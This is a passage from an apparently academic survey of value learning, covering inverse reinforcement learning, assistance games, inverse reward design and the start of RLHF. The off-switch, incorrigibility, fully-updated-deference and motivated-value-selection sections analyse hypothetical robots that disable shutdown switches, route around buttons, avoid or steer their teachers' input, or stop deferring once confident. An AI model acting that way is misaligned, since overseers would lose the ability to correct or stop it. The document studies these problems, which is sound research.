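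Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found that observing noisily rational behaviour in two environments is typically enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The environments must differ in what actions lead to, or in how heavily the person discounts the future, so that no other change to the reward would leave behaviour the same in both. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the constant remains undetermined however many experts the learner watches, but adding the same constant to every reward makes no difference to what the person should do.

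If researchers can choose the environments, they don't need many to infer a reward from behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) gave an algorithm that estimates a reward over *d* states to within ε. The number of environments it needs grows with log(*d*/ε), so doubling the number of states adds only a fixed number of environments.

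The choice of environment still matters a great deal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. Lessons in the first yield a reward that works in both, but lessons in the second, even with unlimited feedback, leave ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. But a robot may not need to identify the reward completely. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward will transfer to new environments if the training environments differ enough, meaning that their transition matrices are linearly independent.

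In practice, nobody can subject a person to floods, fires and future inventions to see what they do. All these results also assume that the learner already knows how the person's choices depend on their reward.

### Splitting conduct into values and mistakes

Suppose the walker goes round the flower bed on dry evenings and crosses it when it rains. The walker may care about the flowers in all weathers but give in to impatience when wet, or may care about the flowers but care more about staying dry. A route-planning assistant should advise the detour on wet evenings in the first case but not in the second.

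Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation alone cannot decide such questions. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits the person if *p*(*R*) equals the observed policy. To make the problem as easy as possible, they suppose that the machine already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, which specifies what the person would do in every state.

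Even then, every reward function fits the observed policy when paired with some planner. The simplest such planner ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. The walker's habits therefore have many explanations.

| Values attributed to the walker | How the walker is supposed to choose | Route a machine pursuing those values would advise |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about flowers in any weather | Well on dry evenings, impatiently on wet ones | Round every evening |
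| Cares about flowers, but more about staying dry | Perfectly | Round when dry, across when wet |
| One point for whatever the walker actually does | Perfectly | Round when dry, across when wet |
| Minus one point for whatever the walker actually does | Perfectly anti-rationally, always taking the worst option | Across when dry, round when wet |
| Nothing matters | By fixed habit, whatever the values | No preference |
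| The first row's values with every sign reversed | The first row's way of choosing, applied to the reversed values with their signs switched back | Across every evening |

Every row predicts the same conduct in every state, so watching the walker in more environments would not show which row is right. This ambiguity can have serious consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy a machine adopts, there is some reward function on which it falls short by at least half of the worst possible shortfall. The machine can't rule out that this is the person's reward function, since any reward function could be.

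When endless hypotheses fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits gives the walker's policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the third, fourth and fifth rows add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The last row is the first with a couple of minus signs added, so a preference for short programs can hardly separate a person's values from their exact opposite.

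The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation has the shortest program, but they would have to know that explanation first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible split takes longer to describe than the degenerate ones, though their support for this is less formal. A full account of someone's irrationality would have to quantify each bias in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures, and may change their minds. If the conjecture is wrong, the simplest explanation might be a sensible one, but its mirror image would still be almost as simple.

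People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that these assumptions don't come from observation. They call them *normative assumptions*, and think a machine will need some too. Setting *b* above zero in the noisy-rational model is already a normative assumption, which rules out the anti-rational walker. But an assumption strong enough to narrow the possibilities to one answer may still give the wrong answer.

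### Wrong models of the person

The noisy-rational model treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. For example, suppose a gardener has nine days to plant bulbs before the frost. Planting takes 1 point of effort, tulips in spring are worth 3 points, and each day's delay harms the bulbs slightly, so a rational gardener would plant on the first day. But this gardener counts everything after today at half its value. Planting today looks worth 1.5 − 1, or 0.5 points, while planting tomorrow looks worth about half of 3 − 1, or 1 point. The gardener therefore puts it off each morning, and plants only on the ninth day, when the alternative is no tulips at all.

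Under a noisy-rational model, each day of waiting is evidence that the gardener doesn't care much about tulips. When the gardener finally plants, the model can explain it only as a fluke or by treating the behaviour on all nine days as noise. A machine that used this model to help the gardener might cancel the bulb order.

A model can predict behaviour well and still make such errors. Suppose the gardener then waters the bulbs daily for 60 days. A model in which the gardener simply enjoys watering predicts all 60 days correctly. Its error becomes apparent only when someone installs a sprinkler and the gardener puts the can away. The longer a goal takes to achieve, the longer a model can be wrong about the goal and still predict behaviour accurately.

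Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman respond by including the systematic mistakes in the model. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this work uses Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences together with specific biases, including short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing the near future). A learner that models these biases can attribute the eight idle days to procrastination and still infer that the gardener wants tulips.

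This is an improvement for the biases that researchers know how to model, but there are hundreds of biases, and a learner will misread any systematic mistake that its model leaves out. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a bias. Putting off the gardening could be procrastination or a reasonable preference for free afternoons, and choosing between them requires another normative assumption.

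### Inferring values from other values

Even a learner with a good model of people's mistakes would observe only a small part of what those people care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. Statistics about similar people can fill some gaps, as when Spotify recommends music. They help less with highly personal circumstances, and not at all with unprecedented catastrophes.

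People make such predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion either, because a scorpion would threaten other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. Many values are instrumental in this way, in that people hold them because of what they expect to follow. A machine that knows some of a person's values and beliefs could therefore infer others, much as it infers values from actions.

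In the formula de Font-Reaulx proposes, the value of an outcome *o* is its intrinsic value *r*(*o*) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes *x*. In the simple version, this can be written as

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_{x}\big[P(x\mid o)-P(x\mid \text{not }o)\big]\,\big[V(x)-V(\text{not }x)\big]$$

with the probabilities taken from the person's own beliefs. Suppose that Miriam would pay 100 points to avoid the flu, and believes that a vaccination cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth 6 points to her, and if she were already immune it would be worth nothing. An inverse reinforcement learner that watched her get the injection might attach the reward to being vaccinated. It would then rate the injection just as highly for an immune Miriam, and it would have learned nothing about her attitude to the flu.

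De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula but no experiment. The method needs accurate values to start from and knowledge of the person's beliefs, which are as hard to observe as their values. A shopper who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because the method assumes that people reason sensibly from ends to means. Its advantage is that once a machine has a few values right, it can extend them to situations that no demonstration covers.

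### From what people want to what is right

A perfect account of someone's values would still be a description of that person, and Hume argued that no description of what is can establish what ought to be without some further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann regard their own result as an instance of this, but they are concerned with what is good by the person's own standards. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) apply the argument to morality in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, observing that few people always tell the truth but that it doesn't follow that lying is ethical.

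They divide alignment methods accordingly. *Mimetic* alignment imitates human activity that bears on values, including preferences and survey answers as well as conduct. *Anchored* alignment ties the machine's behaviour to concepts that are already normative, such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, whereas an anchored one would be honest except where moral philosophers usually allow lying, such as to an armed madman who asks where your spouse is.

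By this definition, both copying behaviour and inferring preferences are mimetic. Kim and colleagues' leading example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist abuse. They also describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because its designers had chosen well-behaved pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people.

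A defender of value learning could supply the missing moral premise by stating that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid but reject the premise, because most people cheat a little, and a machine that cheated a little could do harm. They add that people don't even want to have all the values they observe in others. This objection is strong against a machine that adopts whatever values it observes. It is weaker against a more modest premise, such as that a household robot should help its owner within the law, which doesn't imply that the owner's values are correct. But even the modest premise contains a moral rule that the robot didn't learn by watching its owner.

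Kim and colleagues favour a hybrid, in which principles supply the "ought" and observation supplies facts. Under one of their principles, a person's reasons for acting must still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. A shoplifter steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone in that position stole, the shop would install security and he could no longer get away with it, so the theft fails the test. Driving into a stream of traffic without waiting for a gap may pass in places where drivers expect it and make room. To apply the test to such driving, a machine has to learn what local drivers consider acceptable, which it can do without adopting their opinion. The hybrid makes sensible use of learned values, but people still have to agree on the principles, which Gabriel considered the hardest problem.

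### Norms, memory and giving reasons

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, object specifically to inverse reinforcement learning. Part of their objection is the familiar one that a machine can learn bad behaviour from bad teachers. They imagine a shop selling a trinket for 30 dollars that is worth 60 to the customer, with a punishment of 100 for a thief who gets caught. Buying it gains 30. Stealing it gains 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught, which is more than buying gains whenever that chance is below 30%, and a machine that learns from customers who steal in those cases will learn to steal too.

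Their more distinctive point is that a reward function can be the wrong way to represent a norm. Standard algorithms infer a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, but many obligations depend on the past. *AI Ethics* (2017), a blog post by Kasenberg, gives the example of rent, which you owe only if you haven't already paid it this month.

Arnold and colleagues prove the point with three states, which one can picture as a kitchen, a corridor and a ward. A robot that enters the corridor from the kitchen must go on to the ward, and one that enters from the ward must return to the kitchen. The right move in the corridor therefore depends on where the robot came from, but the state records only that it is in the corridor. Every reward function of the standard kind has an optimal policy that makes the same choice each time the robot is in a given state, and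 in the corridor any such fixed choice is wrong half the time.

To add the missing history to the state, designers would have to know which parts of the past a norm depends on. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) argue in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* that designers who knew this would practically know the norm already. Storing the entire past would not work either, because no state would ever recur and the machine could not generalise. Dewey's value learner scores complete histories, so it could represent any of these norms, but learning such a score remains just as difficult.

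Kasenberg and colleagues also tested a simulated care robot that had to look after a patient if and only if the patient's latest signal was consent. In each of 500 trials, an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm was given 30 correct demonstrations, and the policy it learned took the wrong action in 30% to 70% of time steps. They attribute this to the missing memory of the patient's last signal, but their set-up suggests that the cause was a reward that scored only states. The state recorded whether the robot had just given care, so a robot could have followed the norm from the first signal onwards by obeying each new signal and otherwise repeating its last action. But the algorithm used one feature for each state, and the robot's action affected only whether the next state recorded care, so any reward for states alone would favour constant care or constant neglect. The test is therefore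 evidence against that choice of reward, and the three-state proof is the better argument about memory.

As an alternative, Kasenberg and colleagues infer norms directly, as statements in a logic that includes "always", "next" and "until". They did not run this method on the consent problem, and they concede that it would take a long time to find such a complex norm.

Arnold and colleagues also object on grounds of accountability. People judge conduct by intentions, reasons, norms and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A robot standing in a queue should be able to explain that it wants a ticket, or that this is how queues work, and not just that it learned to stand there. A learned reward consists of numbers, which are hard to inspect or to correct in conversation.

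This seems partly right. We can use a planner's reward function to work out some of what it would have done in other circumstances, such as crossing the flower bed if the detour had taken 12 minutes. Named values, like those in the firefighting simulation, make the numbers easier to interpret. But a machine that has learned a norm as a finite penalty will break it when the gain is large enough, and people don't treat every norm that way. Arnold and colleagues suggest writing some norms as constraints and letting the machine maximise its reward only among the actions that satisfy them as far as possible.

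### What people would want if they knew more

Many of these objections are to *revealed* preferences, so a natural response is to aim for what people would want if they were well informed and thought clearly. De Font-Reaulx mentions someone who smokes only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health, and leaves open whether a machine should help them to smoke. His formula at least suggests how to calculate what smoking would be worth to them if they were well informed, by keeping their basic values and replacing their beliefs with accurate ones. Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 5 points, serious illness is worth −100, and the smoker believes cigarettes raise the risk of illness by 1 percentage point. Smoking is then worth 4 points to them. If cigarettes actually raise the risk by 20 percentage points, correcting the belief lowers that value to −15.

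To do this, the machine has to separate belief from value in the explanation. Another smoker might know the true risk and rate illness at only −5. Smoking would also be worth 4 points to that person, and correcting their beliefs would change nothing. The two smokers behave alike, so the machine would need other evidence, such as what each says about the risk.

It would also need a standard of clear thinking. Philosophers have proposed some, including reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. Armstrong and Mindermann call such proposals underdefined and disputed, and note that the order in which people are asked questions can change how they assess their own values. A designer therefore has to decide what information the idealised person receives, in what order, and when the reflection stops. Choices people make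 after taking advice or thinking longer offer a partial check, but nobody can observe the fully informed version of a person.

Better information doesn't always make preferences more ethical. In Arnold and colleagues' shop example, a customer who believes that two in five thieves get caught will pay for a trinket. If the true figure is one in twenty, the customer's informed preference is to steal it.

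## Learning a person's goals while helping them

In inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person act and then works alone. The person acts as if nobody were watching, and cannot correct a misunderstanding once the robot starts work. In an assistance game, the person knows the goal and the robot must infer it while helping them. Each can respond to the other throughout the task.

In 2014, Fern and colleagues studied a version of this problem that treated the person as part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person a second player, which gives the person a reason to teach. The paper starts from two flaws in plain inverse reinforcement learning and illustrates both with examples involving coffee.

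A robot that watches someone fetch coffee every morning can infer that the person finds coffee rewarding. If it adopts this reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself, but the person would like it to bring them coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore give the robot the objective of maximising the person's reward. The robot doesn't know at first what that reward is, and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about it.

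The other flaw is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask what the steam button does. Standard inverse reinforcement learning leaves out both the teaching and the questions, because it assumes that the person is just doing the task.

### One reward, two players

At the start of the game, chance picks a goal θ. The person sees it and the robot does not, but both know how likely each goal was. At every step they each choose an action, and both score the same reward, which depends on θ. The best pair of policies, π_H for the person and π_R for the robot, maximises

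$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

The robot's belief is a probability for each possible θ, which it updates as the person acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only this belief and the current state, so it doesn't need to remember everything that has happened.

Asking and teaching can both raise the shared score, though the formula doesn't reward either directly. Asking helps for the same reason as under Dewey's rule, and waiting can help too. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether a person wants tulips or daffodils planted, and the person is out until noon. If the robot had to finish learning before it started work, it would have to guess or stand idle all morning. In an assistance game, it can dig the bed, which both flowers need, and ask at noon which to plant.

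Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. An expert working alone would make two staples, for 1.02 points. The robot would infer that θ is below 0.5, take the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are actually worth 45.9 points. If the person makes one of each instead, they score only 1 point, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. The person gives up 0.02 points, and the robot produces 4.1 more. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, although an expert working alone would do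 so only at exactly 0.5.

In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared expert demonstrations with ones chosen to be instructive, across 500 random reward functions. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive demonstrator visited several good spots, and the robot scored significantly better afterwards. However, this simulated demonstrator knew exactly how the robot learned, and few real users would know that.

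### Reading an action as a message

Computing the best strategies is difficult. The game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the planner cannot see part of the state. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the person is rational. In their larger problems, too, the person's best strategy included teaching, and the robot did better when it interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

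*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows how much this interpretation can matter. A person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. From the current position, shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot starts out 80% confident that the person wants B.

If the person puts a block at the side, a robot using plain inverse reinforcement learning assumes that someone who wants A would always do this, while someone who wants B would do it half the time. This doubles the odds of A but raises its probability only from 20% to 33%, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot also completes B. The person has no move that leads to shape A, and assuming a more rational person doesn't help.

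A robot that expects to be taught, by contrast, takes a block at the side to mean A, because someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to leave no doubt. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best joint strategy in a class of games where goals and actions can be matched up in this way. But a person who wants B and puts a block at the side without thinking will get A. Earlier researchers raised this worry about people who are not trying to teach. Lazarski and Fisac answer that the robot is at least more responsive, so the person has more control over what it does.

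### When a robot lets itself be switched off

A robot pursuing a fixed goal has a reason to keep its off switch out of reach, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. In the game, the robot can act immediately without consulting the person, or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which scores 0.

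Suppose the robot is considering digging up an overgrown bed. It thinks there is a 75% chance that the person would welcome this, which would be worth 4 points, and a 25% chance that the person treasures the bed, in which case digging it up would be worth −8. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8, or 1 point on average. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, the bed is dug up only when the person would welcome it, so waiting is worth 0.75 × 4, or 3 points on average.

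| Chance that the person welcomes the digging | Act at once | Wait, if the person never errs | Wait, if the person errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 3.88 | 3.96 | 3.56 |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |

If the person never errs, waiting for their decision is never worse than acting at once, however confident the robot is. The robot gains from waiting because it learns from the decision whether its plan is good, but this gain shrinks as its confidence rises and is zero at 100%. If the person can err, a sufficiently confident robot can do better by acting without waiting. At 75% confidence, waiting is best unless the person errs more than 40% of the time. At 99%, an error rate of just over 2% is enough to make acting at once better, and at 100%, any error rate is enough.

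Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about the plan's value *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from waiting is

$$\Delta=\sigma^{2}\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, and π′ measures how sharply that probability rises with the plan's value. *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in the person's decision, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person pressed the switch at random.

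Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not have an off switch. Designers who try to make a robot safe by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants also make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between too much certainty and too little. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first sends the robot a signal about their preferences. In this version too, a robot facing a fallible person leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

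### Errors in the robot's assumptions

These results assume that the robot's model of the possible goals is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when it is wrong. A robot can do a safe job worth 1 point or a risky job worth either 2 points or −50, depending on the person's tastes. The two values are equally likely, and only the person knows which applies. In one robot in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot scores the risky job at +54 when it is really worth −50.

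The person can object, and the faulty robot may correctly infer their tastes from the objection. But it scores the risky job at either 2 or 54, both higher than 1, so nothing the person says will stop it. Even if every other robot behaves perfectly, the average result is −1.05 points. Adding a shutdown option worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to choose it.

If engineers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command, the person can order the safe job and shut down any robot that starts the risky one, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will use any way around the button that it finds. A large reward for shutting down would make sound robots shut down too. A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by carrying on makes the outcome depend on trivial details. For example, if the robot could gain slightly by reusing the button's parts, it would still avoid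 the button.

Carey concludes that a shutdown button should depend on as little as possible, ideally on a small module that engineers can verify separately. The rest of the robot must also have no incentive to remove that module, a problem Carey leaves open. Carey seems right to me about what the off-switch theorem can guarantee, since people need the button most when other parts of the design have failed.

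### Treating a written reward as evidence

One way to reduce the risk from a badly written reward is for the robot not to take it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. In symbols,

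$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(b\;E[\,w^{*}\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\mid \tilde w,\tilde M\,]\big)$$

The designer writes the weights *w̃* but means *w*\*, and *M̃* is the environment they had in mind. The expectation is the average true value of the paths ξ a robot would take in *M̃* if it followed *w̃*. φ(ξ) lists the features of a path, and *b* measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses *w̃* to infer a probability for each possible *w*\*.

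Suppose a designer tests a robot only in gardens without ponds, and writes a reward that doesn't mention ponds. Any weight on ponds would have produced the same behaviour in those gardens, so the robot should be uncertain how the designer feels about driving through one. A planner that maximised the average of the possible rewards would ignore this uncertainty, because the average is itself a single reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the planner score each path by the lowest reward it gets under any of several plausible reward functions.

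They tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer's training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the written reward favoured reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten about. A robot that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, while a robot that treated it as evidence largely avoided it. Treating the reward as evidence also worked when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings and no feature for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the three known types. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The other robot's inference was harder because it had to explain behaviour planned on already classified terrain and also work out how uncertain its explanation was.

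A robot that uses this method to avoid anything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer instead. The method also requires that the rewards the robot considers include the true one, or something close to it. It could help with a sign error that the designer's tests never exposed, but not with one in the inference itself.

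### A robot that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from their decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that with other sources of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. For the robot that is 75% confident about the digging and has an owner who errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 2.5 points. Disabling the switch and finding out the truth by studying its owner, if it could, would be worth 2.8 points, after a deduction of 0.2 for the studying.

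The essay *updated deference* turns this into a general objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a response from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed assistance games. An uncertain machine defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it would do better to learn this by observing people and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no more reason to defer than a machine with a fixed goal. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

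This matters if the machine's final conclusion is wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to ask people, but no answer about colours would make it give up paperclips.

The essay considers several solutions to this problem. Designers could make the machine believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people, but then it would have little reason to think that people will pursue the goal well after switching it off. They could make human behaviour compatible with every goal the machine considers possible, but a capable machine could probably find a plan that serves all those goals better than people do. If the machine can never resolve some of its uncertainty, it will act on the average of the remaining goals. For example, if the possible goals are making paperclips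 and making staples, filling half the universe with each will probably score better than anything people would do.

A defender of assistance games can reply that a machine with the right starting assumptions would learn the right goal, so its refusal to defer would do no harm. The essay accepts this, but argues that nobody knows how to write such assumptions down. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports the essay, because it shows that even complete knowledge of human behaviour leads to different values under different assumptions about human error. Another reply, based on a footnote in *The Off-Switch Game*, is that people may know relevant facts that the machine doesn't, even when it knows their goals perfectly. This reason to defer weakens as the machine comes to know more than they do. Uncertainty about goals therefore looks useful while a machine is learning from people, but much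 less dependable as a permanent safeguard.

### Gaining by steering the lesson

A machine that learns its values from people may be able to influence what they teach it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that it could choose whom to ask, ask when they are tired, or use leading questions. In his example, an agent gives equal probability to the view that only baking cakes has value and the view that only causing deaths does. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which view is right.

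A badly designed agent judges the future by its present values, under which a cake and a death are each worth half a point. If it asks, it expects an equal chance of baking one cake or causing three deaths, for an average of 1 point. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5 points, so it doesn't ask. Dewey's rule avoids this mistake and makes asking worth an average of 2 points.

Even under that rule, an agent can go wrong if it can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", but its values don't change until it hears the word. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1 point, while staying ignorant still scores 1.5, so it would avoid asking. If its options were instead three cakes or one death, it would want to ask, and would accept losses elsewhere to hear "cake".

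Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. The agent's actions may not change the probability it expects, on average, to assign later to any view of what is right. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" must therefore favour cake already. The rule must also hold conditional on any fact. Otherwise, an agent could still gain by avoiding a message such as "the right option is the harder one".

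In an assistance game, the person's goal, θ, is fixed before the robot acts, and the robot's questions only reveal it. A robot that updates its beliefs correctly therefore obeys Armstrong's rule, because its beliefs already account for any answer it can predict. This protection depends on the goal staying fixed, and the standard model doesn't cover cases where the robot can change what the person wants, for example through persuasion.

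Armstrong was unsure how to build an agent that follows the rule, and also proposed a simpler design. Whenever the agent's values change from *u* to *v*, it receives a compensating reward so that it neither gains nor loses. It then has no reason to block or encourage the change. But it also has no reason to protect its ability to learn, and it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

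### Building houses in Minecraft

Most early experiments with assistance games had only a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an AI assistant build a house together in a version of the block-building game Minecraft, but only the person can see the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point. Some of the work, such as digging the foundations, requires little knowledge of the blueprint, while the decorations require a lot.

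As Laidlaw and colleagues note, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the best assistant for a person with a fixed policy is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after several adjustments, it built only 7% of the house.

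The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, works out the goal and decides what to do in separate steps. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing system AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

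The assistant also needed a realistic simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Models that copied the recorded actions predicted well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best model combined copying with planning.

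Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. The first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions, much as a language model learns to continue text. The second started from the first and was trained further to copy an expert human assistant. The researchers tried 540 combinations of settings for this further training.

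| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also preferred AssistanceZero to the copying assistant. Each participant built the same house once for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated the copying assistant 1.7 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it would remove the rest of the extra blocks.

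The results in the table are weaker evidence against imitation in general than they appear, because the copying assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation as often as it needed, on houses whose blueprints determined the correct score. The designers also knew that the goal was always a blueprint, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the true goal is not among those the assistant considers possible.

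Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how the same approach could train language models but did not test it. Each message would count as an action, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and fooling the simulated user would bring no reward if the judge detected it. For programming tasks, the judge could be a set of tests the user never sees, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs the user had missed.

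## Learning a score from people's comparisons

The designers of the Minecraft assistant had a blueprint, so they could score every block it placed. There is no such reference for scoring how helpful an answer to a legal question is, but people can usually pick the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train a machine.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. First, people compare pairs of the machine's outputs. Second, a reward model, a network that gives each output a score, learns to predict their choices. Third, the machine produces more outputs, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards those with higher scores. RLHF is a form of value learning because the reward model can rank outputs that no person has ever produced.

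### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs *i* and *j* have scores *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, the probability that a person prefers *i* is

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

This is the noisy-rational model with two options and *b* set to 1. Only the gap between the scores matters.

Suppose people compare replies to the same question. Reply A beats reply B in 80 of 100 comparisons, and B beats reply C in 60 of 100. The odds of A over B are 4 to 1, so their scores differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. The odds of B over C are 1.5 to 1, so their scores differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The gap between A and C must then be ln 4 + ln 1.5 = ln 6, so the formula predicts that A will beat C in 6 of 7 comparisons, though nobody has compared them. If people later choose A over C only 70 times in 100, the prediction is wrong,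 and no three scores can fit all the data exactly, so the best fit will only approximate the results.

A language model can produce far too many replies for people to compare them all. The reward model therefore reads the prompt *x* and the reply *y* and computes a score *r*(*x*, *y*). Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

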